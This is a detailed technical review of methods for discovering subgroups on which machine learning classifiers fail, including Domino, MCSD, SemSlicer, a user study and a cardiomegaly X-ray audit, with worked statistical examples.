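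In step 4, Domino compares the share of a cluster's images that belong to each class with the share the model assigns to that class, and adds up the differences. If 90% of a cluster's images show cars and the model finds cars in 30%, the difference is 0.6 for "car" and 0.6 for "not car", or 1.2 in total. A cluster with equal numbers of missed cars and false alarms would score zero, however many errors it contained. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by starting from clusters that each contain almost entirely one type of error or one type of correct answer.

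The subtraction in step 5 removes what the images share with others of their class, so that Domino can describe a cluster of cars as "interior" rather than "car". Domino chooses phrases from a fixed list, which for one collection of photos was the 10,000 most frequent words in the English Wikipedia. For X-rays and EEG recordings of brain activity, the team trained its own embeddings and took the phrases from doctors' reports.

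Domino's descriptions can also be wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) applied Domino's last step to a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, and got the word "man". Subtracting the average embedding for women from the group's embedding may have left a direction that points towards men. A person therefore still has to look at the images and decide what they share, a step that *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested with users.

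### The weight on labels and predictions

In step 3, Domino looks for the clusters that maximise this log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σ<sub>i</sub> log Σ<sub>j</sub> P(S<sub>j</sub>) × P(z<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>) × P(y<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup> × P(ŷ<sub>i</sub> | S<sub>j</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>

Here i indexes the images and j the clusters. P(S<sub>j</sub>) is the share of images in cluster j, z<sub>i</sub> is an image's embedding, y<sub>i</sub> is its true label and ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the model's prediction. Each cluster has its own normal distribution of embeddings, defined by a centre and spread, and its own proportions of labels and predictions. The algorithm estimates the probability that each image belongs to each cluster, uses these probabilities to re-estimate the clusters, and repeats both steps.

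The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the clustering. When γ is zero, the last two factors equal 1, so Domino just groups similar images, and there may be no cluster with many errors. When γ is very large, the embeddings hardly matter, and the clusters approach the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of true label and prediction. For example, all missed cars then form one group, even if the photos look very different.

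Suppose that all the images show cars and that there are two equally large clusters. The model recognises 95% of the cars in cluster A and 20% of those in cluster B. Two photos have the same embedding, which fits A four times as well as B, but the model recognises the car in one and misses it in the other. With the clusters held fixed, these are the probabilities that each photo belongs to B:

| γ | Photo with the missed car | Photo with the recognised car |
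|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. A small γ would let the embedding outweigh the errors, because the embedding has 128 dimensions and their effects multiply. Here, misses are 16 times as common in B as in A, so with γ at 10 the embedding would have to favour A by a factor of 16<sup>10</sup>, about a trillion, to offset the miss. If each dimension favours A by just 24%, the product is also about a trillion.

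No formula gives the right value of γ. Domino advises users to lower it when the groups seem incoherent and to raise it when the model does not underperform on them.

### Testing the method with planted subgroups

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so nobody can say what share of them a method finds. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built test cases with planted subgroups, which are subgroups with a known error pattern. They took datasets with detailed annotations, used the annotations to cause a weakness, and hid them from the discovery method. They planted three kinds of subgroup:

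| Kind | How the team created it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | Removed most examples of a subclass from the data | Subclass makes up 1% to 10% of its class |
| Correlated | Selected images so that the target usually appears with another attribute | Correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Noisily labelled | Gave some members of a subclass the wrong label | 1% to 30% of labels wrong |

The team then trained a model on each dataset and kept the case if accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the planted subgroup than on the rest of the data. This produced 1,235 cases: 984 with ordinary photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with EEG recordings.

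In one demonstration, a model was trained to detect neckties in photos of celebrities, selected so that ties and glasses had a correlation of 0.8. If half the people wore a tie and half wore glasses, 90% of tie wearers would also wear glasses. The model correctly reported "no tie" for 99.1% of all people without a tie, but for only about half of the people without a tie who wore glasses. The demonstration reports this lower figure as 51.9%, but its printed code counts false alarms instead of correct answers, so the true value is probably 48.1%.

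The main score is precision-at-10. Domino ranks the images in a group by their probability of belonging to it, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted subgroup. In the necktie example, all ten showed people with glasses and no tie, so the score was 100%. When a method returns several groups, the score uses the one that best matches the planted subgroup.

This score is generous in two ways. A method can get full marks by finding only ten members of a 500-person subgroup. The scorer also uses the hidden annotations to pick the best match, and a real auditor does not have those annotations.

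In another respect, the test may be too strict, because a trained model can have real weaknesses that nobody planted, and a method that finds one gets no credit. The team therefore also simulated models whose errors were random outside the planted subgroup. Methods often scored higher on these simulated models, partly because the performance gaps were also larger.

### What Domino found and missed

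Domino identified 36% of the 1,235 planted subgroups, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. According to the abstract, it also produced a subgroup's exact name in 35% of cases, but naming was tested only on ordinary photos. In that test, the correct name or a synonym ranked first for 34.7% of rare, 41.0% of correlated and 39.0% of noisily labelled subgroups, or about 39% on average when weighted by the number of cases.

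The benefit of training the embedding on text is less clear than the overall result suggests. For simulated models on ordinary photos, CLIP's mean precision-at-10 was 0.57, 9 points above an embedding trained only on images. For trained models on ordinary photos, the two embeddings did equally well, and both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points. On EEG recordings, text helped with both simulated and trained models, but there were only 30 cases of each.

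The mixture model did best on rare and noisily labelled subgroups. On ordinary photos it reached a precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of the next-best clustering method. On correlated subgroups in photos, a baseline that returned the cells of the confusion matrix did better than the mixture model. The necktie example suggests that this is because a single cell can already match the planted subgroup, as when nearly all false alarms involve people with glasses. Correlated subgroups make up 57% of the 1,235 cases, so an auditor should check the confusion matrix before trying anything more complicated.

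Domino missed 64% of the planted subgroups, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden weakness. Suppose half of all models have one such weakness, Domino finds it 36% of the time, and the auditor never mistakes a harmless cluster for a real problem. An audit with no findings then lowers the probability of a hidden weakness only from 50% to 39%.

Even when Domino finds one weakness, it may miss others. If a model had three weaknesses and Domino had an independent 36% chance of finding each, it would find at least one 74% of the time but all three less than 5% of the time. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could create a false sense of security, and recommend also testing on representative, accurately labelled data.

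### Benchmarks that only contain named groups

Planted subgroups come from annotations, so the benchmark measures whether a method can rediscover subgroups that people had already labeled. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that this makes the evaluation depend on the quality of the annotations and may overlook other patterns of failure. For example, when they searched celebrity photos of people without blond hair, they found a group of errors on women in photos with a vintage look. They could find no annotation for this style, so a benchmark built from the annotations could not have counted this discovery as a success.

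The objection matters because auditors least need slice discovery where annotations exist. A success rate measured on annotated properties may not hold for properties that nobody thought to annotate, which may be harder to recognise or describe.

*GH-ESD*, a later benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), goes further in the same direction. The team collected the errors of several object detectors and an image segmentation model on over 12,000 images. Three researchers defined 42 types of failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. The team then replaced all predictions outside these types with the correct answer, which makes scoring unambiguous but removes every weakness the three researchers did not list.

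Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, instead created images whose properties they knew completely. Each image showed simple shapes that varied in features such as colour, size and texture, and the model had to detect a square. The team mislabelled every training image in one to three chosen groups, so that the model learned to fail on them, and checked that it was about 99% accurate elsewhere. This let them count false findings as well as missed weaknesses.

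A weakness counted as found if the groups with at least 80% of their images inside it together contained at least 80% of its images. In a second test with real photos, both thresholds were 50%.

| Method | Weaknesses found, artificial images | False findings, artificial images | Weaknesses found, real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
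| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, the team's own method, clusters images using a two-dimensional map of the classifier's internal representation and the classifier's confidence. All four methods found fewer weaknesses in real photos despite the easier thresholds, and they did worse when a model had several weaknesses. Many failures on the artificial images came from merging two weaknesses into one group. The table omits false findings for real photos because the team could not rule out that an apparently false group was a real weakness they had not planted.

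### Measuring coherence without annotations

Yu and colleagues propose a measure of coherence that needs no annotations. They link each image to the ten images with the closest embeddings and define the manifold compactness of a slice S as

MC(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ<sub>i,j in S</sub> q<sub>ij</sub>

where |S| is the number of images in the slice, and q<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. If a slice has 100 images and 700 of their 1,000 neighbour links lead to other members, its compactness is 7. The whole dataset would score 10, so comparisons make sense only between slices of the same size.

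The name refers to the idea that embeddings lie on a curved surface, or manifold, in a space with many dimensions. A straight line between two images may pass through empty space, but links between close neighbours tend to follow the surface.

The team's algorithm, Manifold Compactness based error Slice Discovery (MCSD), looks for images with high loss that are also neighbours. It gives each image a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and maximises

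Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> L<sub>i</sub> + λ × Σ<sub>i,j</sub> w<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub> q<sub>ij</sub>

where L<sub>i</sub> is the model's loss on image i and λ sets the importance of coherence. The weights may add up to at most a fixed share of the number of images, usually 1% or 5%. The images with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the auditor removes these images and runs the search again.

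Suppose the limit is 50 images and two candidate slices reach it. One consists of scattered errors with an average loss of 3 and a compactness of 1, while the other has an average loss of 2 and a compactness of 6. When λ is 0, the scattered slice scores higher, at 150 to 100. The compact slice scores higher when λ is 1, at 400 to 200, and the scores are equal when λ is 0.2.

Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on the 886 publicly available cases from the Domino benchmark. They found that the models did better than average on some of the planted subgroups, so they used only the worst-performing subgroup in each case. The table gives precision-at-10, with compactness in brackets.

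| Method | Correlated | Rare | Noisily labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% (4.78) | 28.7% (2.67) | 43.2% (4.20) |
| Domino | 36.2% (4.14) | 52.5% (4.06) | 51.7% (5.53) |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% (2.93) | 18.1% (1.59) | 29.4% (3.30) |
| MCSD | 47.4% (6.22) | 61.1% (7.81) | 60.6% (8.71) |

MCSD's lead in compactness is expected, because compactness is part of what it maximises. Its lead in precision-at-10 is better evidence, because the search did not use the annotations from which that score is calculated. PlaneSpot came last here but first in the tests by Plumb and colleagues, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on the benchmark.

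In a separate test on celebrity photos, a model recognised blond hair in 76.4% of blond people. MCSD found a slice of blond people in which the model recognised it in only 33.8%, and all the sampled photos from this slice showed men. Adding photos of blond men to the training data raised accuracy on the model's worst annotated group from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random photos raised it to 42.4%. This suggests that MCSD had found a real weakness, which more photos of blond men could reduce.

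### Does compactness answer the objection?

Compactness addresses part of the objection, because it can give a high score to a group that has no name in the annotations. But the evidence that it measures coherence still comes from annotations. First, it ranks the four methods in almost the same order as precision-at-10 does. Second, the version that Yu and colleagues published at AAAI 2026 includes a test on celebrity photos, in which compactness always increased when they narrowed a group by sex or hair colour. They expected the variance of the embeddings to fall, but it rose from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men. The test shows that CLIP places people of the same sex and hair colour near each other, but it is weaker evidence about properties that nobody annotated.

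A compact group can also be unhelpful. On chest X-rays of ill patients, MCSD found a slice with 31.5% accuracy, compared with 45.5% overall, and the sampled images were all frontal views. Frontal views are standard, so this hardly explains why the model did worse on these patients. Compactness scores also cover only the groups a method returns, so they don't measure how many weaknesses it missed.

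Coherence can also mean something other than looking alike. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call a slice coherent if the model is wrong about its members for the same reason. They estimate how much removing a given training image and retraining the model would change the loss on a test image. They treat two errors as having the same cause if the same training images influence both.

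When only the model's last layer counts, the similarity of two images becomes

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

where x is an image's representation in that layer, y its true label and p the model's predicted probabilities, with one entry per class, and the primes mark the second image. Suppose three photos of cars have the same representation. The model gives "car" a probability of 10% for two of them and 95% for the third. The first factor is 1.62 for the two missed cars but 0.09 for a missed and a recognised one, so the missed cars tend to end up together without a weight like γ. The method needs the training data and the model's gradients, however, which an outside auditor often lacks. Wang and colleagues also tested it on benchmarks with planted subgroups, so the objection applies to their results too.

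### No control of false discoveries

Domino includes no significance test. It returns as many groups as the user asks for, even if the model's errors are random. Plumb and colleagues measured a 7% rate of false findings, but all the models they tested had at least one planted weakness, and Domino does not guarantee that the rate will stay below 7%.

Because the search favours misclassified images, even a real group can look worse than it is. Testing the groups on held-out data, the usual remedy, does not work if Domino assigns the new images, because its published code uses their true labels and the model's predictions as well as their embeddings. In the example with two identical embeddings, the missed car would go to cluster B and the recognised one to cluster A even if both photos were new, so cluster B would have low accuracy on any data. For a valid test, the auditor has to assign new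 images by their embeddings alone, or turn the group's description into a rule, such as "photos taken inside a car", and apply it without looking at the predictions.

MCSD avoids this problem within each class because it trains a small network to recognise members of the slice from their embeddings. Testing on new data changes the measured accuracy substantially. With λ at 0, the search selects the 5% of blond people with the highest loss. The model misclassifies about a quarter of blond people, so its accuracy on the selected photos must have been zero. Its accuracy on test photos that the network assigned to the slice was 27.8%.

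Yu and colleagues report no significance test for their slices, but the slice of blond men would easily pass one. The published accuracies for blond people are consistent with a slice of 133 test photos. If the model's true accuracy on these photos were 76.4%, the standard error would be 3.7 points, and the observed 33.8% is more than 11 standard errors lower. They chose λ by requiring accuracy in the slice to be at least 15 points below average on a held-out half of the validation data. This rule guards against trivial gaps but does not limit the probability of a false discovery.

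Zhang and colleagues come closer to a statistical test. A language model proposes hypotheses about what causes failures, such as "bicycle at night", and a second model scores how well each object fits the hypothesis. One version of their method keeps a hypothesis if errors increase with this score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. But it applies the same threshold to each hypothesis, however many the language model proposes. It also tests for the trend at several scales, which makes a chance finding more likely. Slice Finder, the tool for recorded attributes, includes a procedure meant to account for the number of tests.

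An auditor can add the missing control by fixing the membership rules, collecting new images and applying a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. Small groups are again a problem. The slice of car interiors in Domino's demonstration had 15 photos. Suppose the model recognises 85% of cars in general, and the auditor tests ten groups with 15 new photos each. The model would have to miss at least 7 cars in a group for the result to pass the corrected threshold of 0.005. If the model recognised only 60% of the cars in a group, the test would detect this 39% of the time.

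## A user study: whether discovered groups lead people to correct conclusions

In a real audit, someone looks at the photos in a group and decides where the model fails. Tests with planted subgroups leave out this step. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Nari Johnson and colleagues tested how often people get it right. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of photos and described the kind of photo they thought a model failed on. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on photos that matched each description.

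### The task

The model detected objects in everyday photos from COCO, a large public dataset. The study covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. The researchers planted no weaknesses in the model, so any pattern in the errors arose naturally. Every photo in a group showed the object the model was meant to detect, so every error was a missed object.

The groups came from Domino, PlaneSpot and a baseline that drew misclassified photos at random. The baseline imitates a developer who scrolls through a model's mistakes. Each source supplied four groups per object, for 60 groups in total.

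Every participant saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing where they came from. For each group, the screen showed 20 photos, with red borders around the ones the model got wrong. The participant wrote one description of those errors, such as "broccoli on pizza", marked the photos that fitted it and rated how difficult the task was from 1 to 5. Three people described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

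### Checking a written description

Finding every photo that fits each of 180 descriptions would have taken too long, so Johnson and colleagues worked with samples:

1. Rank the photos of the object by their similarity to the description, using CLIP embeddings.
2. Look through the top 80 and keep up to 40 that really fit, without knowing the model's error rate on them.
3. Drop the description if fewer than 15 photos fit.
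4. Compare the model's accuracy on these photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos most similar to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli".
5. Count the description as correct if accuracy is at least 20 points lower on the photos that fit it.

Written criteria kept step 2 consistent. For "people feeding a giraffe", a photo had to show a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food.

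Step 4 uses a sample because CLIP tends to rank clear, typical views highest, and these are easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 top-ranked photos but in 58% of all broccoli photos. Comparing a description's top-ranked photos with all photos of the object could therefore hide a real gap.

### How often the descriptions were correct

The table gives the results of this procedure and two variations, with approximate 95% margins calculated from the published standard errors. The first variation compares the matching photos with all photos of the object. The second does the same but ranks photos by how much better they fit the description than they fit the object's name alone.

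| Source of the groups | Main procedure | Compared with all photos | Different ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% (± 13 points) | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% (± 15 points) | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% (± 13 points) | 53% | 89% |

In the main procedure, only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant (p = 0.0007, compared with p = 0.06 for Domino and PlaneSpot). Domino came first and random errors last in all three versions, and when the researchers changed the 20-point threshold. But Domino's share of correct descriptions ranged from 53% to 89%, so the ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot also reverses the result of Plumb and colleagues, who found that PlaneSpot recovered more planted weaknesses than Domino.

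Descriptions based on a random sample of errors were correct about a third of the time, perhaps because some kinds of photo are so hard that they turn up in any sample of mistakes. Domino's contribution is therefore the 38-point improvement over that baseline. About a quarter of the descriptions based on its groups were still wrong.

Participants found groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. Their descriptions of these groups also fitted about 13 of the 20 photos, compared with 9 for random errors. The two methods did not differ significantly on either measure.

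### Why a convincing group can mislead

Descriptions that fitted most of the photos were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. For the two discovery methods, the rank correlation between the number of matching photos and correctness was 0.06. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions.

Suppose a model finds the giraffe in 83% of 1,000 photos. In 200 of them the giraffe stands behind a fence, and the model finds 166 of these giraffes, which is also 83%. A discovery method looks for similar photos with errors and returns ten of the 34 fence photos in which the model missed the giraffe. The viewer concludes that the model fails on giraffes behind fences. In fact the model is just as accurate with a fence as without one, but the viewer never saw the 166 fence photos in which it found the giraffe.

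Johnson and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the wrong descriptions, because the methods are designed to return groups with high error. Domino, for example, tends to separate a photo the model got wrong from a similar one it got right. As a result, the photos in a group can share an obvious property but be a biased sample of all photos with that property.

A group can also mix several kinds of error. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) ran Domino on a model that had failed to recognise a person in about 6% of 202,599 celebrity photos. Domino's top group contained 64% of these errors. One property is unlikely to explain so many mistakes, so a viewer who names one will probably describe only part of the group.

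Viewers also often described the same group differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Different descriptions of a group can all be correct, but an audit with a single viewer would record only one of them.

### Collecting every example that fits

The remedy for an incomplete group is to collect all the examples that fit the description, including those the model got right. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, call this semantic data slicing and built a tool for it, SemSlicer, which works on text. An auditor who suspects that a filter for toxic comments makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims could search for "muslim" or "islam", but would miss a comment that mentions only Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer instead has a language model read every comment:

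1. Turn the description into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslim?" A language model or a person can refine the wording.
2. Choose eight varied examples from the data and have a strong language model answer the question for each.
3. Give the question and the eight answers to a smaller, cheaper model, which answers the question for every text in the dataset.
4. Collect the texts with the answer "yes" and measure the accuracy of the model under audit on them.

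The eight examples are optional. The labelling model collects texts without access to the audited model's predictions, so errors in those predictions cannot influence which texts are included. An auditor can therefore test the resulting group on held-out data.

Yang and colleagues compared the collected texts with 26 known subgroups using the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). Precision (P) is the share of collected texts that belong to the subgroup, and recall (R) is the share of the subgroup that the tool collects.

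| Dataset | Subgroups | F1, automatic | F1, with a person editing the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test comments for hate-speech filters | 7 | 85% | 89% |
| Test sentences about hotels | 6 | 79% | 85% |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 67% | 74% |
| Real online comments | 8 | 57% | 59% |
| All | 26 | 72% | 76% |

Labelling 6,000 online comments for one subgroup cost about $1.70 in the automatic version. The team estimated that crowdworkers would have cost $432.

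The automatic version found all seven subgroups on which the audited models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. However, the team tested all 26 subgroups at the 5% level, which would produce about one false alarm by chance even if none had a real gap.

### Sources of error in the collected set

Rare subgroups are hard to label accurately because even a low rate of wrong "yes" answers can add more false members than there are real ones. Suppose 30 of 6,000 comments belong to a subgroup. A labelling model that finds all 30 but wrongly accepts 1% of the rest adds about 60 false members, so its precision is only a third.

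These extra comments also distort the measured gap. If a toxicity filter is wrong on 40% of the 30 comments and 10% of all others, it makes 12 errors on the real members and about 6 on the additions. Its error rate on the collected set is 18 / 90, or 20%, so a gap of 30 points looks like one of 10. Gannamaneni and colleagues derive a correction:

true error rate = [e<sub>in</sub> × q − e<sub>out</sub> × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

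Here e<sub>in</sub> is the error rate on the collected examples, e<sub>out</sub> is the error rate on the rest, p is the precision, and q is the share of the rest that lie outside the subgroup. In this case q is 1, so the formula gives (20% − 10% × 2/3) / (1/3) = 40%.

The correction assumes that the audited model does equally well on group members whether or not the labelling model recognises them, and likewise for non-members. This assumption often fails, because a blurred photo can confuse both models. In the celebrity photos, which CLIP labelled, the measured error rate for women wearing hats was 38%. The correction raised it to 61%, and the rate based on human annotations was 69%. For people with a hat and no beard, the correction raised the rate from 33% to 69%, well above the true 51%.

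Wrongly collected examples can also create an apparent gap. SemSlicer's false alarm was about comments on gay people. The filter was 71% accurate on these comments but appeared to be 64% accurate, which may be because SemSlicer included comments about trans people, on which the filter was 53% accurate.

Some apparent mistakes come from the human labels used for comparison. Yang and colleagues checked 40 online comments that counted as wrongly collected and judged that 24 belonged. For example, human annotators had not linked one comment that mentioned "scripture" to Christianity.

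The wording of the description matters too. One researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and received many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher had wanted texts about unequal power, and mostly agreed with the results after changing the request. Automatic rewording can also make results worse, and in one version it reduced the F1 score for comments about immigrants from 80% to 22%. The language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer labelling errors, but a better model cannot remove the ambiguity in a vague description.

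The freedom to reword a description also creates a statistical risk. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 2,361 social science hypotheses. Even the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and these were more often missed effects than false ones. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and wording produced a significant result. An auditor should therefore settle the wording before looking at the audited model's errors, and have people check a sample of the labels.

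For images, Zhang and colleagues' method uses models to write and apply the descriptions. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because it found no consistent trend in the errors. Of its 102 descriptions, 74% matched a failure that human experts had defined, and together the descriptions covered 90% of those failures. However, a language model judged the matches. The results remained stable when the team used the Benjamini-Hochberg method to correct for the number of hypotheses.

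### Limits of the study and later work

The experiment by Johnson and colleagues was small. Its significance tests treated the descriptions as independent, although three people described each group and each person described 12. If the three descriptions of a group were always right or wrong together, each condition would effectively have only 20 observations. Domino's lead over random errors would then be about 2.6 standard errors, which is still fairly strong evidence, but its lead over PlaneSpot would be only 1.6.

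The researchers also dropped 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found too few matching photos. If all of these were wrong, Domino's share of correct descriptions would fall from 73% to just over half. This rule tends to exclude rare kinds of photo, which an auditor could easily overlook.

The photos used to check participants' descriptions came from the same collection that the methods had searched, and the paper doesn't mention removing photos a participant had already seen. Suppose 12 of 40 matching photos had been on the screen, all of them errors, and the model was right on 80% of the other 28. Its accuracy on all 40 would be 56%, low enough to confirm a false description. Random errors have the same problem, so it casts more doubt on the percentages than on the ranking.

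Both discovery methods date from 2022. The participants were students looking at everyday objects. Radiologists looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that students would miss, or might read familiar explanations into a group.

No later study appears to have repeated the central measurement. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) observed 13 data scientists exploring subgroups in a table of airline passengers but did not score their conclusions. Five of them wondered whether the patterns were due to chance or misleading correlations. *HiBug2* (2025) asked four practitioners which of two tools they preferred. *DEXTER* (2025) had 100 crowdworkers read automatically generated reports about whether a classifier had a gender bias, so they did not have to interpret groups of images themselves.

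One of the 15 students asked for a way to check a description right after writing it, and some newer tools allow this. In *VISLIX* (2025), an expert can type a description, see the matching images and save the group if the results are as expected. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should instead search for examples that contradict the description, because people tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe.

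## Chest X-rays: auditing a classifier for enlarged hearts

A radiologist found the best-known hidden subgroup in chest X-rays by looking through the errors of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how the radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. The researchers then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain and compared the model's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain, so the overall AUROC of 0.87 gave little sign of the problem. Since a drain is the usual treatment, the model did worst on untreated patients,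 who are in the most danger.

Using a simple method to cluster the model's internal representations partly recovered this split. Drains appeared in 17% of the collapsed lungs in a cluster with many errors and in 84% of those in a cluster with few. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method hardly separated the known subgroups. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

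Drains also help to explain a performance gap between men and women. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that models gave higher collapsed-lung scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had the condition. In one dataset, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. The models' performance differed significantly between the sexes, but not when the test data had the same share of drains for both. The team's clustering also suggested that models for atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, might rely on ECG cables. Among patients without the condition, ECG cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the cluster where the model performed worst and 10% of those from the cluster where it performed best.

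### The cardiomegaly audit

In these studies, the researchers already knew about drains or labelled the suspicious feature by hand. Bissoto and colleagues tested whether subgroup discovery could work as a routine audit. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) using CheXpert Plus, a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They used 178,684 images for training, 22,263 for validation and 22,281 for testing.

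The model was 87% accurate on the test images. It detected only 47% of enlarged hearts (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 94% of the other images (its specificity). These figures imply that about 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a model that always answered "no" would have been about 85% accurate.

The audit used a simplified version of Domino:

1. Convert each validation image into a CLIP embedding and shorten it.
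2. Fit 15 clusters to the embeddings and the model's predictions, using Domino's mixture model without the true labels.
3. Assign each test image to a cluster by its embedding and prediction.
4. Compare each cluster with its complement, meaning all the other test images, on accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC.
5. Apply a Bonferroni correction to the p-values.

The team set γ, the weight on predictions, to 10. They had chosen this value in an earlier paper, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), because larger values made the subgroups much less coherent. In public reviews of that paper, reviewers asked for subgroup sizes and significance tests, and the 2026 audit includes both.

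Leaving out the true labels partly fixes Domino's problem with held-out data. A test image's true label can no longer affect which cluster the image is assigned to, but the model's prediction still can.

The table compares the 15 discovered subgroups, which had between 223 and 4,354 images each, with 17 larger groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, type of view and other diseases.

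| | Discovered subgroups | Recorded attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Significant differences in accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |
| Significant differences in sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

The ranges come from the paper's detailed results; its abstract gives slightly lower upper limits for accuracy, 90% and 94%. The detailed results list a specificity of 10% for patients with edema (fluid in the lungs), which appears to be a misprint. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity, so with a sensitivity of 47% and an accuracy of 80%, the specificity must have been about 90%.

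Bissoto and colleagues conclude that subgroup discovery exposes larger performance gaps than recorded attributes do. The largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, although the tests treat images as independent and some patients have several images.

### Describing a subgroup by its records

To find out what the images in a subgroup had in common, the team built a metadata profile, a list of the recorded attributes that are unusually common or rare in it. For a category such as "male", they measured the difference with Cohen's h:

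h = 2 arcsin √p<sub>1</sub> − 2 arcsin √p<sub>2</sub>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the category's share of the subgroup and p<sub>2</sub> is its share of the remaining images. For numeric attributes such as age, the effect size was the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. The profile included an attribute if the effect size was at least 0.3 and the difference was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all pairs of subgroups and attributes.

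A subgroup that is 60% male would just reach this threshold if the other images were 45% male. A subgroup would also just reach it if 5% of its patients had a property found in 0.5% of the others. An attribute in the profile may therefore apply to only a small minority of the subgroup. For instance, "Pacific Islander" appears in the profile of subgroup A10, but this does not mean that most of its patients were Pacific Islanders.

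Image type was the characteristic most strongly associated with the subgroups. Side views mostly formed their own subgroups, as did frontal images in which the beam entered from the back (PA) rather than the front (AP). The distinction between PA and AP matters for this diagnosis because AP images make the heart look larger. Sex was mildly associated with five subgroups.

Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Subgroup A6 had no strong association with any attribute, and A5 was described only by the model's positive predictions, which were an input to the clustering. A4 and A14 had the same description, "support devices, unknown", but the model detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that clinicians may not be able to tell from such subgroups what failed or why. It proposes a method that estimates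 named properties, such as age band or image quality, from the image and calibrates the estimates on a small labelled sample. The results are easier to read, but the method can only examine properties that someone has listed.

When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, an embedding trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps stayed about the same size, but the explanations an auditor would see changed. Four subgroup descriptions now included lung diseases, up from none, and the number of subgroups described as partly or wholly unknown fell from seven to three. A subgroup of older patients appeared, and the association with body mass index (BMI) disappeared.

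### Tests with known subgroups

The team also tested the method on X-rays with two artificial marks, a bright vertical line and a hospital tag. In the training data, each mark appeared on 80% of images with an enlarged heart and 20% of the others, so the model could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each mark was equally common in both classes.

The method produced separate subgroups for images with neither mark, only the line, only the tag, and both. An auditor who knew only about the line would have found a much smaller gap than the two marks caused together. The test was easy because the team designed the marks to have a strong effect. The marks also influenced the model's predictions, which the clustering used.

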